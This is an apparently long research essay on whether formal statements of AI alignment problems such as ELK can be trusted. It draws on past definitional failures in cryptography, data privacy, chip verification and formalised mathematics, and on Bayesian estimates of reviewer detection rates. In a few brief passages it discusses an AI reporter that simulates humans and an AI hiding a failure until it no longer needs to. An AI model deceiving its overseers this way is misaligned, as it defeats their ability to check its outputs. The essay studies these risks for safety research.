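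Matolcsi gave the ambitious plan about a 0% chance of working, and recalled that people at ARC usually gave it 10–20%. Christiano, now ARC's executive director, gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

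## What happened when other fields tested their definitions

AI safety researchers have been writing formal problem statements for only about a decade. Cryptographers have done it for more than forty years, and people in data privacy, hardware design and formalized mathematics have also had time to find out which of their statements were wrong.

### Semantic security

Encryption is supposed to keep a message secret. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, say that someone who knows the encryption algorithm and sees the encrypted message should learn nothing about the original.

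No public-key system can literally do this. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, so an attacker with unlimited time could encrypt every possible message until one matched. Cryptographers therefore adopted a definition, semantic security, that limits the attacker's computing time. It requires that seeing the encrypted message barely improves what an attacker can efficiently work out about the original.

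Semantic security is much stricter than requiring that nobody can decrypt the message. Suppose a general sends either "attack" or "retreat", and the system always encrypts the same word in the same way. The enemy can encrypt both words with the public key and see which result matches the general's message, which reveals the order without decrypting anything. Semantic security rules out every such system, so encryption has to involve some randomness.

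Cryptographers also proved that semantic security is equivalent to a condition that is easier to work with. The attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one and guesses which it was. The system passes if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than a coin flip. The equivalence is reassuring because the two definitions express the concern differently, although both could still leave out the same thing.

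Both definitions are incomplete because they only consider an attacker who listens. Goldwasser and Micali's own system encrypts each bit separately, and anyone can flip an encrypted bit by multiplying it by a publicly known number. A person who intercepts an encrypted yes-or-no vote can therefore reverse it without learning what it was. To deal with this, cryptographers added stronger definitions for attackers who alter messages or get some of them decrypted. In 2009, Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz found discrepancies in the best known of these, which people had considered well established. But nobody had to abandon semantic security, and the later definitions build on it.

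### Signatures that fit two keys

The standard definition of a secure digital signature dates from 1984. A scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can forge Alice's signature on a new message, even after having her sign any other messages they choose. The definition captured what people wanted at the time, which was that nobody else could sign for Alice.

Some signature schemes that meet the 1984 definition of security still let Bob claim Alice's signature as his own. Koblitz and Menezes (2019) illustrate this in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* with an online lottery. Players sign the numbers they choose, and a winner claims the prize by showing the public key that verifies the signature. After the draw, Bob creates a new key under which Alice's signature on the winning number is also valid. If he gets to the lottery office first, he collects her prize. This is called a duplicate-signature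 key selection attack.

With RSA, a widely used signature scheme, the attack can be simple. A public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and a signature s is valid for a message m if sᵉ leaves remainder m when divided by n. (In practice m is a scrambled and padded version of the message.) Bob already has s and m, and he can choose the key. If s is 50 and m is 8, he can take e = 1 and n = 50 − 8 = 42, because 50 leaves remainder 8 when divided by 42. A careful program would reject such an unusual key, but a cleverer choice gives a valid one.

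Researchers described attacks of this type in 1999, fifteen years after the definition. In 2015, Andrew Ayer found one against a draft of the protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine (*Duplicate Signature Key Selection Attack in Let's Encrypt*). Under the draft, a website owner proved control of a domain by publishing a signature in its DNS records, which only the owner can edit. Without editing those records, an attacker could choose a key that made the owner's existing signature valid for the attacker's own request. The server would then find the expected signature and give the attacker a certificate for the owner's website.

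Ayer reported this on 11 August 2015. Let's Encrypt soon blocked the attack by requiring each request to start and finish with the same key. By 19 November it had replaced the signature in the DNS records with a fingerprint of the key. Browsers didn't yet trust Let's Encrypt's certificates, so the attack never put the public at risk.

Whether the 1984 definition was wrong depends on what you compare it with. Ayer blames the protocol for misusing signatures, since the definition never guaranteed that a signature belongs to only one key. Koblitz and Menezes call the definition inadequate, but they also explain that before the internet nobody had a motive to claim another person's signature. Both descriptions seem right. The definition addressed the concern it was written for, but later users had a different concern and didn't check whether the definition still applied (in the notation used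 earlier, S stayed the same and R shrank).

They also point out that the standard attacks would have failed if signers had always included their public key in the message and recipients had checked for it. No proof needed this safety margin, so a designer who included only what the definition required would have left it out.

### A repair that nothing could satisfy

The obvious repair was to add the missing properties. Cremers, Düzlü and colleagues (2021), in *BUFFing signature schemes beyond unforgeability and the case of post-quantum signatures*, set out three:

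- **Exclusive ownership:** a signature is valid under only one public key.
- **Message-bound signatures:** a signature is valid for only one message, even if someone chose the key maliciously.
- **Non-resignability:** someone who sees a signature on a message they don't know can't produce a signature on that message under another key.

They then checked the six schemes that had reached the third round of a competition for signatures that quantum computers can't forge, run by NIST, the American standards agency. Two of the six, Dilithium and Picnic, had all three properties. FALCON lacked exclusive ownership and non-resignability, and GeMSS lacked all three. The Libsodium version of Ed25519, an existing scheme not designed to resist quantum computers, did better than several of the new candidates. Cremers and colleagues also proposed a low-overhead transformation, called BUFF, that was supposed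 to give any scheme all three properties.

In 2022 NIST asked for further signature schemes and listed these properties as desirable, and six submissions explicitly referred to BUFF. But *On the (In)Security of the BUFF Transform* (Don, Fehr and colleagues, 2024) showed that almost no scheme could satisfy the definition of non-resignability. The definition let the attacker have some side information about the unknown message, as long as the message remained hard to guess. A signature on that message under the attacker's own key can count as side information, and the attacker can then submit that signature. If the message is easy to work out from its signature, the attacker works it out and signs it. Only a small and artificial class of schemes avoids both attacks.

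The first definition was too weak, and part of its repair was nearly impossible to satisfy. The flaw lasted about three years. A published proof that BUFF met the definition was also wrong, which may be why nobody suspected the definition sooner. Cremers and colleagues revised their paper to remove the side information. Don and colleagues proved that a modified transformation satisfies a slightly weaker definition in an idealised setting. It remained unclear whether the original transformation satisfied any meaningful version of the definition until Huang, one of Don's colleagues, announced a proof that it does.

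### Proofs about simplified systems

Other failures came from the description of the system, with the definition of security playing a smaller part. TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Koblitz and Menezes trace a cycle in which someone proves a version of it secure, an attacker exploits something the proof left out, and the designers change both the protocol and the model:

| Year | Event |
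| --- | --- |
| 2001 | Krawczyk proves that the method of encryption in TLS 1.0 is secure, using a model without padding, the filler added to a message before encryption |
| 2003 | Canvel and colleagues recover parts of messages by observing whether the recipient rejects altered ones for bad padding or for another reason |
| 2006 | TLS 1.1 removes most of the difference in timing between the two kinds of rejection |
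| 2011 | Paterson and colleagues prove TLS 1.1 secure if a rejection doesn't reveal its cause |
| 2013 | AlFardan and Paterson attack TLS 1.1 using the small difference in timing that remained |
| 2018 | TLS 1.3 stops using this mode of encryption |

In 2009 Yehuda Lindell gave what he called a rigorous proof that Bluetooth pairing is secure, but in 2018 Biham and Neumann broke the pairing protocol. When two devices pair, they exchange points on a curve, each with an x and a y coordinate, and use them to compute a secret key. Each device then shows a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. Biham and Neumann intercepted both points and changed y to zero. The six-digit numbers depended only on x, so they still matched, and a quarter of the time both devices ended up with a key of zero. Lindell had treated each point as a single abstract object and computed the number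 from the whole object, so his proof covered a version of the protocol that would have caught the attack but that nobody was using.

Koblitz and Menezes list thirteen more types of protocol where a faulty security model undermined a claimed proof. They set out to collect failures and don't count the definitions that held up, so we can't infer from their list how often definitions fail. Other cryptographers have also disputed their criticism, and an earlier paper of theirs, *Another look at security definitions* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2013), appeared despite very unfavourable reports from both referees. They still see a use for security proofs, because a proof rules out certain kinds of attack and people can then concentrate their testing on the others.

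### Christiano's comparison with early cryptography

Christiano used cryptography as a precedent for his own method. In *My research methodology*, he wrote that early modern cryptographers told stories about how someone might learn something about your secret, and that these stories only gradually turned into definitions such as semantic security. Research on interactive and zero-knowledge proofs likewise began with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning". He acknowledged that most of theoretical computer science gets through this informal stage quickly, but he didn't think alignment had clearly taken longer than usual, because few people were working on it the way he was.

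A commenter whom the comparison had made much more pessimistic asked Christiano why it hadn't had the same effect on him. Christiano said he might become more pessimistic if someone took him through concrete cases of analyses that were wrong in subtle and surprising ways. His impression was that theorists can usually describe hypothetical attacks on a practical system, and that the attacks succeed because nobody makes preventing them a priority. He guessed that even a layperson with a theoretical background, such as himself, could quickly find attacks on almost any system with a security proof that the proof didn't exclude. He also thought that people don't expect security proofs to cover every attack, and he had written several himself that were only meant to rule out large classes of attacks.

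The cases above give him partial support, because people had described some of the weaknesses in advance. Researchers had known about duplicate-signature attacks for sixteen years when Let's Encrypt drafted its protocol. The designers of TLS 1.1 knew about the remaining timing difference and thought it was too small to exploit. The 2011 proof came with a warning that it might not apply if rejections revealed their cause.

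However, Krawczyk wrote in 2001 that current practical implementations of the protocol were safe, so not everyone treated the proofs as partial. The Bluetooth flaw was also subtle. Cryptographers already knew that devices should check the points they receive, but apparently nobody noticed for nine years that the proof and the product computed the six-digit number differently. The definition of non-resignability failed in pure theory, where a lack of priority can't explain the failure. This looks like the kind of case Christiano said might change his mind.

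He also resisted the comparison because cryptographers face attackers who would exist anyway, whereas alignment seems to him to be more about not creating an attacker. This difference is real, but it applies mainly to the AI systems. A researcher looking for a flaw in a definition does much the same job in both fields.

Before using an algorithm whose failure would be catastrophic, Christiano would want to prove whatever could be proved, show how the system might fail if key claims were wrong, and test it on hostile inputs. He would also make the training conditions as bad as his arguments allowed.

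### From k-anonymity to differential privacy

Hospitals and statistical agencies want to publish data about people without exposing anyone, and removing names isn't enough. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching his date of birth, sex and postcode in "anonymous" hospital data against a public voter list. She and Pierangela Samarati proposed a condition called k-anonymity, which Sweeney set out in full in 2002. It requires every record in a published table to share its identifying details with at least k − 1 others, so that nobody can narrow a person down to fewer than k records.

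This table is 3-anonymous:

| Postcode | Age | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 021** | 30–39 | Diabetes |
| 021** | 30–39 | Diabetes |
| 021** | 30–39 | Diabetes |
| 024** | 40–49 | Asthma |
| 024** | 40–49 | Asthma |
| 024** | 40–49 | Asthma |

If your neighbour is in the table, lives in postcode 02139 and is 34, you can't tell which of three records is hers, but all three show diabetes, so you know her diagnosis. You can learn everyone else's diagnosis in the same way, without identifying their records.

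Machanavajjhala and colleagues pointed this out in 2006, four years after Sweeney's paper, and proposed l-diversity. In its simplest form, each group must contain at least l different diagnoses. The following year, Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian showed that a table can meet this requirement and still reveal private information. A group whose diagnoses are gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer meets it for l = 3, but if you know your neighbour is in that group, you learn that they have a stomach disease. Similarly, if 1% of the people in a table have a certain virus but half of one group does, that group meets the requirement for l = 2, yet anyone known to be in it appears to have a 50% chance of being infected.

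The same condition also excludes harmless tables. A group in which nobody has the virus isn't 2-diverse, but it reveals very little, since 99% of people don't have the virus. In a table of 10,000 people, only 100 have it. Every group must include at least one of them, so a publisher could make at most 100 groups and would have to blur everyone's details much more than necessary.

Li and colleagues instead proposed t-closeness, which requires the mix of diagnoses in each group to differ from the mix in the whole table by no more than t. This deals with both examples, but it limits what anyone can learn from the data. If t is zero, every group has the same mix, and a researcher can't find out whether the disease is more common among older people.

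All three conditions apply to one table at a time. Suppose your neighbour has been to two hospitals, and each publishes its own table. Her group in one table has diabetes, asthma and flu, and her group in the other has diabetes, an ulcer and cancer. Diabetes is the only diagnosis in both groups, so she probably has it. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith described attacks like this in 2008. Tightening the condition on each table doesn't fix the problem, because neither hospital knows what the other will publish.

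Differential privacy avoids this by setting a condition on the method of publishing, whatever table comes out. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006, the same year as l-diversity, so it wasn't a response to every attack just described. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set of outputs O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O].

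An old survey technique satisfies this. In a survey about drug use, each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has taken drugs says "yes" three-quarters of the time, and someone who hasn't says it a quarter of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. No single answer proves much, but a researcher can still estimate how many people have taken drugs. If the same person takes part in a second survey, the two values of ε add up, so the guarantee weakens by a known amount.

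Differential privacy also left out part of the original concern. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius had suggested that published statistics should reveal nothing about a person that an observer couldn't have learned without the statistics. Dwork showed that this goal, which is much like semantic security, is impossible if the statistics are to be useful. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who weren't in the study. Encryption avoids this difficulty because the intended reader has a key and the attacker doesn't, whereas a reader of published statistics may also be the attacker. Differential privacy guarantees only that a person's taking part makes little difference to what others can learn about them.

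A breaker can still exploit the value of ε, which the definition leaves open. In 2017 Tang and colleagues examined Apple's software and found that it allowed a total ε of up to 16 per day across everything a person's computer sent. At that level the ratio in the definition can be nearly 9 million, which guarantees almost nothing. The definition also assumes exact random numbers, but computers round them. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that this rounding could reveal what standard methods of adding noise were meant to hide. Still, the definition has lasted twenty years, far longer than the three conditions on tables.

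### Specifications that pass for the wrong reason

Chip designers use programs called model checkers to test whether a design meets a specification in every possible sequence of events. A typical specification is "whenever there is a request, an acknowledgement eventually follows". If the model checker finds a violation, it shows the engineer a sequence of events that leads to it. Otherwise, it reports a pass without further explanation.

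A design in which requests never occur will pass, even if the reason is that somebody connected a wire wrongly or described the chip's surroundings in a way that rules out requests. The engineer sees a pass and doesn't notice the mistake. Beatty and Bryant had warned about this kind of pass by 1994, and in 1997 Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's laboratory in Haifa published an efficient way to detect it for a large class of specifications.

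Their method replaces part of the specification with something harder to satisfy and runs the model checker again. Here it replaces "an acknowledgement eventually follows" with "false", so the design can meet the new specification only if there are never any requests. If the design passes this check too, the original pass was vacuous. If it fails, the model checker produces a sequence of events that contains a request. Because the design passed the original specification, this sequence is a non-vacuous example of meeting it, and the engineer can check that it looks sensible.

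Replacing "there is a request" with "true" makes the specification require that acknowledgements keep coming whatever happens. A device that acknowledges constantly, regardless of requests, passes both versions, so its original pass was vacuous too. Kupferman and Vardi later extended this approach to a much broader range of specifications.

Beer and colleagues reported that in the first verification runs of a new design, typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously, meaning they passed without testing what they were supposed to test. Every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the description of the design's surroundings. This is one laboratory's summary of its own experience, and it applies to first runs, not finished chips. Still, vacuous passes were this common even though professionals were writing short, precise statements about systems they had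 designed themselves.

The method can't detect every degenerate solution. A device that acknowledges each request a million years later passes the original specification and fails both of the harder versions, so its pass isn't vacuous. The engineer has to notice that "eventually" has no time limit. But the method takes little effort, and people can use a similar one on a problem statement written in English. They can replace one clause with something much more demanding and check whether the proposed solution still passes. If it does, the clause didn't have the effect its author thought it had.

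### Erdős problem 124

Automated provers now test the formal statements of open problems, much as model checkers tested specifications. In late November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev reported that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, had solved the nearly thirty-year-old Erdős problem 124 in about six hours, working from its formal statement alone.

The problem is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of several different whole numbers d₁, d₂ and so on, with each power used at most once. Each dᵢ must be at least 3, and the sum of 1/(dᵢ − 1) must be at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, that sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6, which is exactly 1.

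If the powers can include d⁰, which is 1, the answer follows from Brown's criterion. The criterion applies to the list of all the powers in order (1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on). If each power is at most 1 more than the sum of everything before it, every positive whole number is a sum of items on the list. For any power x on the list, the powers of dᵢ that come before it add up to at least (x − 1)/(dᵢ − 1). Adding this up over all the dᵢ gives at least x − 1, as the criterion requires.

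In a harder version, the powers must start at d¹ or higher, and the numbers must have no common factor. Without the three 1s, the same calculation for 3, 4 and 7 only guarantees a sum of x − 4, so the criterion no longer applies. Erdős and his co-authors asked about this version in 1996, but a later paper of his left out the restriction, and Aristotle solved a formal statement that followed the easier wording. This was a source error, in the terms of *Formal Conjectures*. The proof was correct, but it didn't settle the harder version.

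A larger sample followed in early 2026. Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an AI system on 700 Erdős problems that were listed as open, and mathematicians assessed 200 of its answers. They judged 63 technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant. The other 50 relied on readings he hadn't intended, which often made the problems trivial.

So about four in five of the correct answers were degenerate, but the share of problems that were badly worded could be much smaller. Problems that resist serious attempts for decades are mostly hard, so a prover that tries hundreds of them will tend to succeed on the few whose wording allows an easy solution. The same selection would affect any automated search for solutions to alignment problems. Even if few statements have a loophole, those few could account for most of the apparent successes.

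### Whether failures show up in use

In each of these fields, someone eventually had evidence of the failure that others could check. A cryptographer who claims to have broken a system can demonstrate it by decrypting a message. A model checker prints the sequence of events that leads to the failure. In mathematics, an expert who reads a three-line proof of a famous problem will suspect that the problem was misstated, and can compare the statement with what Erdős wrote elsewhere.

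Privacy failures are harder to notice, because a person whose diagnosis leaks may never find out. Researchers had to look for these failures deliberately, but they could confirm them because the true identities were available somewhere. Sweeney could match hospital records with the voter list, and anyone who tests a method on their own data already knows whose record is whose.

A failed solution to ELK may produce no such evidence, because the users of a human simulator will be satisfied whether or not the diamond is still there. If the failure does become visible, that might be because the AI no longer needs to hide it. Let's Encrypt had three months to redesign its protocol after Ayer's report, and TLS stayed in use through nearly two decades of attacks and repairs, but an AI system capable enough to cause a catastrophe might not leave time to fix a failed solution.

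The experiments that Friedl and colleagues call for could recover some of this evidence, much as privacy researchers can test a method on their own data. An experiment can expose a bad definition before anyone depends on it, if the failure also occurs in models weak enough for people to check.

The more mathematical restatements are easier to test. When ARC asked for a way to verify circuits, it noticed without deploying an AI system that random sampling would satisfy the first version. But this only tests whether the statement has a trivial solution, not whether a non-trivial one would make a trained model safer. That second question is more like the one the Let's Encrypt designers didn't ask about signatures, and they learned the answer from someone who tried to break their protocol.

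## How much a failed search for counterexamples shows

The first duplicate-signature attack was described fifteen years after the 1984 definition of a secure signature, and that single example was enough to show a gap in the definition. The earlier lack of counterexamples was only weak evidence that the definition was adequate, because hardly anyone had been looking for that kind of attack.

One degenerate solution refutes a problem statement, once people have checked that it meets the stated conditions without addressing the concern that motivated the statement. A search that finds no flaw supports the statement only to the extent that the search was likely to find any flaw that existed.

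### What three failed searches are worth

Suppose a statement has a 50% chance of being flawed, and a reviewer finds the flaw 70% of the time when there is one. Out of 200 such statements, 100 are flawed. The reviewer finds the flaw in 70 of those and approves the other 30, along with the 100 sound statements. So 30 of the 130 approved statements are flawed, or about 23%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds. When a reviewer approves a statement, the odds that it is flawed are multiplied by

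Pr(approve | flawed) / Pr(approve | sound).

Here the ratio is 0.3/1. The odds of a flaw start at 1 to 1, so one approval brings them to 0.3 to 1, which is a 23% chance of a flaw. If three reviewers search independently and all approve, the odds fall to 0.3³ = 0.027 to 1, and the chance of a flaw is 0.027/1.027, or about 2.6%.

That result depends on the word "independently". Suppose instead that the missed 30% are flaws that no reviewer can see. The first reviewer approves 30 flawed statements, the second approves the same 30, and so does everyone after that. The chance of a flaw stays at 23% however many reviewers join in. The middle column below is a compromise, in which a tenth of all flaws are invisible and reviewers miss the others independently, still catching 70% overall:

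| Failed searches | No flaws invisible | 10% of flaws invisible | 30% of flaws invisible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 12.6% | 23% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 9.9% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 9.1% | 23% |

The three cases give the same result after one failed search. By the tenth, the result depends mainly on how many flaws the searches cannot find. It also depends on how likely a flaw was before any search. If 80% of statements like this one are flawed, the chance that it is flawed after three failed searches is 10% in the first column and 55% in the last.

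The way a problem is written down can hide a flaw. *Theoria* (2026), a paper on checking informal reasoning, distinguishes two ways an error can go undetected. In a judge failure, the written argument exposes the error and the judge misses it. In an exposure failure, the format doesn't represent the error as anything that even a perfect judge would reject. Adding judges can fix only judge failures. Lindell's proof about Bluetooth is a good example of an exposure failure, because someone who read only the proof would have seen no y coordinate to check.

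So far we have assumed that reviewers never object to a sound statement. Real reviewers sometimes do, which is why the ratio divides by the chance that they approve a sound statement. A reviewer who rejects nine statements in ten without reading them "catches" 90% of the flawed ones but also rejects 90% of the sound ones, so their approval doesn't change the odds that a statement is sound. This problem mostly goes away if reviewers have to support each objection with a degenerate solution that others can check, but it is serious when they only give a verdict.

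### Planting flaws to test the reviewers

The 70% was an assumption, but people can estimate the real figure by planting flaws. They can remove a clause from a statement that everyone thinks is good and see whether reviewers who haven't seen the original find the degenerate solution that the clause ruled out.

Removing conditions from ELK's problem statement would produce several planted flaws, or seeds. Removing the loss condition would make a good seed, because a predictor that always forecasts an empty room would then satisfy the statement. Removing the limit on training computation would make a poor one, because there might still be no useless solution for a reviewer to find.

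*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test design for scientific papers that would also work for formal problem statements. Each paper appears in four versions, one clean, to measure false alarms, and three with planted errors. The twelve errors cover every combination of four types and three severities, from subtle to blatant, and are spread over three copies so that none looks suspiciously bad. The paper warns that its planted errors may not match those that occur naturally.

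Planted errors also need checking, because the detection rate comes out too low if a reviewer is marked down for ignoring something that isn't an error. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that one author checked 40 planted errors that had already passed automatic filters, and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors.

Small experiments leave a lot of uncertainty about how often a reviewer catches flaws. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted flaws, the measured rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. If a problem statement had a 50% chance of being flawed before that reviewer searched it, one failed search would lower the chance to somewhere between 13% and 34%.

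The same 20 seeds can also show whether two reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. If each catches 70% and their misses are independent, about 2 of the 20 seeds should get past both reviewers. If they miss the same flaws, 6 will. This number is worth recording because it determines which column of the table applies.

Planted flaws can't represent flaws that nobody can see, because whoever plants a flaw has already thought of it. A partial remedy is to test reviewers on statements that experts once trusted and later found to be wrong, such as the 1984 signature definition or the first definition of non-resignability. This requires reviewers who don't know the history, and they are harder to find now that many reviewers are AI systems, which have probably read about both cases.

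### Measured detection rates

No published study seems to have measured how often people or AI systems spot flaws in alignment problem statements. The closest evidence comes from formalised mathematics, where the task is to decide whether a formal statement means the same as an informal one.

The largest comparison is in *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,527 Lean statements already labelled faithful or unfaithful, most of them AI-written versions of textbook exercises. The researchers first ran automatic tests that don't require knowing the intended meaning. The tests look for a counterexample, check whether the hypotheses contradict one another, and drop each hypothesis in turn to see if it was needed. When a test flagged a statement, it was right 88% to 96% of the time, depending on whether an unneeded hypothesis counted as a flaw. But the tests caught only 5% to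 8% of the unfaithful statements. The rest were true and consistent but had the wrong meaning, for example because a quantifier was in the wrong place, and such errors can be found only by comparing the statement with the informal text.

An AI judge that read both versions caught 87%. Giving it the results of the automatic tests didn't improve its accuracy. It was much less reliable on the graduate-level statements, where it flagged 78 of 143 and was right about 40 of those 78.

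*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on 178 harder problems, from postgraduate to research level. Three models judged each formalisation three times, and the majority of the nine votes decided. Two mathematicians judged the same formalisations and settled their disagreements by discussion. The mathematicians accepted only about 18% of those that compiled in Lean. The AI panel approved about 9% of the faithful formalisations and about 7% of the unfaithful ones, so its approval was almost no evidence that a formalisation was faithful.

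Zhang and colleagues compared two AI judges with three human reviewers who didn't know the judges' verdicts. They used 60 textbook statements translated by Harmonic's Aristotle, of which 53 compiled. A majority of the reviewers found 6 of those 53 unfaithful, and the AI judges had caught 4 of the 6.

The table puts these results on one scale. Most of the entries follow from the published precision and recall by arithmetic, and the last column is the ratio from Bayes' rule, which was 0.3 in the example:

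| Reviewer | Unfaithful statements caught | Unfaithful share, all statements | Unfaithful share, approved statements | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic tests, broad reading (Che and colleagues) | 8% | 60% | 59% | 0.93 |
| One AI judge (Che and colleagues) | 87% | 61% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Two AI judges, textbook statements (Zhang and colleagues) | 4 of 6 | 6 of 53 | 2 of 46 | 0.36 |
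| Nine-vote panel, undergraduate (Han and colleagues) | 44% | 20% | 14% | 0.62 |
| Nine-vote panel, postgraduate and research (Han and colleagues) | 93% | 82% | 77% | 0.70 |

The last two rows show that a single figure can mislead. The panel caught 93% of the unfaithful statements in the harder set because it rejected nearly every statement. In the undergraduate set, 86% of the statements it approved were faithful, but 80% of all the statements in that set were faithful to begin with. Approval was about equally strong evidence of faithfulness in both sets, and less than half as strong as a failed search by the imaginary reviewer with the 70% detection rate.

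Subtle changes seem hardest to catch. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) reports that an AI judge detected obvious fabrications in formalised logic problems but missed some altered premises and substituted predicates. However, several of the paper's analyses rest on very few cases.

People aren't a perfect standard either. In *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators compared human-written formal statements with the originals in two well-known collections and found errors in 16.4% of the statements in one and 38.5% in the other. They counted a statement as wrong if it supplied an answer that the original question had left open, which some people would forgive. Seven AI models then judged the same items and were right 77% to 86% of the time. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, any two human reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. One disagreement was over whether a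 formal statement has to assert a property that already follows from the type of object it mentions.

An older experiment tested something closer to an AI safety specification. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people rules for a robot team playing capture the flag, written in a formal language, and asked whether every plan that followed the rules would win. Participants could answer that the rules were valid (every such plan wins), that no plan could satisfy them, or that some plan satisfied them but lost. They were right 45% of the time. They did well when the rules were valid, but were wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a loss, which is the case where a degenerate solution exists. They were about as confident when wrong as when right. Most were unfamiliar with formal methods, but those who knew the subject tended to be especially overconfident.

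These rates are hard to apply to a statement like ELK's, which has no correct informal sentence to check it against. But people who study alignment statements spend months on them, whereas these reviewers gave a quick verdict. A detection rate of 70% for a single expert search doesn't seem absurd, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming it.

### Checking in both directions

Han and colleagues also built a test that performed far better than their panel of judges. For each intended theorem T, they wrote a set of smaller theorems, called shadows, that together are equivalent to T. A formalisation passes if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply it. The first check catches statements that are too weak, and the second catches statements that are too strong. The test matched the experts' verdicts 98.8% of the time.

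The best AI system produced 110 formalisations that compiled. Of these, 20 passed both checks, 5 passed only the check that they were not too weak, 20 passed only the check that they were not too strong, and 65 passed neither. So a reviewer who ran only the first check would have accepted 5 bad formalisations, and one who ran only the second would have accepted 20.

Someone who tests an alignment statement can borrow half of this. They can list particular solutions that an adequate statement must exclude, such as the human simulator, and others that it must allow, such as the direct translator. What they can't do is prove that the list is complete. Lean could verify that the shadows capture T because T was already a formal statement that experts trusted, and if an alignment researcher had one of those, the problem would be over. (Even the experts slipped once, and withdrew a topology problem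 after finding an error in its reference statement.)

### Formalisations that agree

A different sort of evidence comes from people who formalise the same idea separately and arrive at equivalent definitions. In the 1930s logicians wanted to know what it means for a function to be calculable by a fixed procedure that needs no insight. Alonzo Church proposed one definition, Kurt Gödel another based on a suggestion of Jacques Herbrand's, and Alan Turing a third based on an imaginary machine. The definitions look very different, but they pick out exactly the same functions. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that they capture the informal idea, and almost everyone accepts it.

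Suppose two independent formalisations each have a 50% chance of being right, and two wrong ones would coincide only 5% of the time. Both are right with probability 0.25, and both are wrong in the same way with probability 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. If they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.25/0.2625, or about 95%. But if the second author followed the first, agreement was certain, so the chance is still 50%. The logician Georg Kreisel raised this worry about the Church–Turing thesis when he asked what excludes a systematic error. Gödel wasn't persuaded by Church's definition. He changed his mind because of Turing's analysis of what a person with pencil and paper can do, which is an argument about the informal idea itself.

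Several formalisations of the shutdown problem disagree with each other. For example, the 2015 list rules out an agent that starts a copy of itself without a button, but Thornley's doesn't. Either at least one of the lists is missing something, or they represent different concerns. Such disagreements are useful because each one supplies a specific case to think about. If the formalisations ever converge, their agreement will be considerably weaker evidence that they are right because many of their authors read the same papers.

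### Squeezing an informal idea

In a 1967 paper, Kreisel also found a way to prove that a formal definition matches an informal idea, using logical validity as his example. Informally, an argument is valid if its conclusion holds whenever its premises do, whatever the words in it refer to. Logicians have two formal versions of this idea for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". An argument is derivable, or in D, if the usual rules of proof lead from its premises to its conclusion. It is in V if it has no counterexample among structures built from sets.

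V might seem too generous. Some collections, such as the collection of all sets, are too large to be sets themselves, so perhaps an argument could fail only there. If Val stands for the informally valid arguments, the reasoning goes:

1. D ⊆ Val. Each rule of proof plainly preserves truth, so whatever they derive is valid.
2. Val ⊆ V. A valid argument has no counterexamples anywhere, so it has none among sets.
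3. V ⊆ D. This is Gödel's completeness theorem, which is ordinary mathematics.
4. The three inclusions form a circle, so D, Val and V are the same.

Kreisel's argument uses two judgements about informal validity, each much easier to accept than a full definition, and connects them with the completeness theorem, so he never had to define informal validity. The argument doesn't depend on anyone having searched for counterexamples. It doesn't work for second-order logic under its standard reading, because completeness fails there. The philosopher Peter Smith has added that the notion of informal validity in the argument is already fairly refined, and that people without logical training may not have anything so definite in mind.

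To squeeze an alignment concern, a researcher needs a condition A that clearly suffices to relieve it, a condition B that any solution clearly has to meet, and a proof that whatever meets B also meets A. In ELK's Game of Life example, A could be that every answer matches the predictor's own probabilities, and B could be that the answers are right wherever people can check them. The human simulator meets B but not A, so no such proof is possible for these two conditions. A researcher could strengthen B, as long as every good reporter would still clearly have to meet it. Nobody has completed a squeeze for a trained network, but even a failed attempt shows which solutions are in dispute, namely those that meet B but not A.

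### Carnap's criteria

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought it was a mistake to ask whether a precise concept is exactly right. In 1950 he described explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a precise one, and gave four criteria for doing it well. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (meaning that it leads to general laws or theorems), and as simple as the other three allow. Zoologists' concept of fish did well by these criteria. It excluded whales, which people used to call fish, and biologists could say far more about the narrower category.

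Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck pointed out a tension between the first and third criteria, which they called the paradox of adequate formalisation. A formal concept has to depart from the informal one to add much to what people already knew, but then it may no longer be a formalisation of the same thing.

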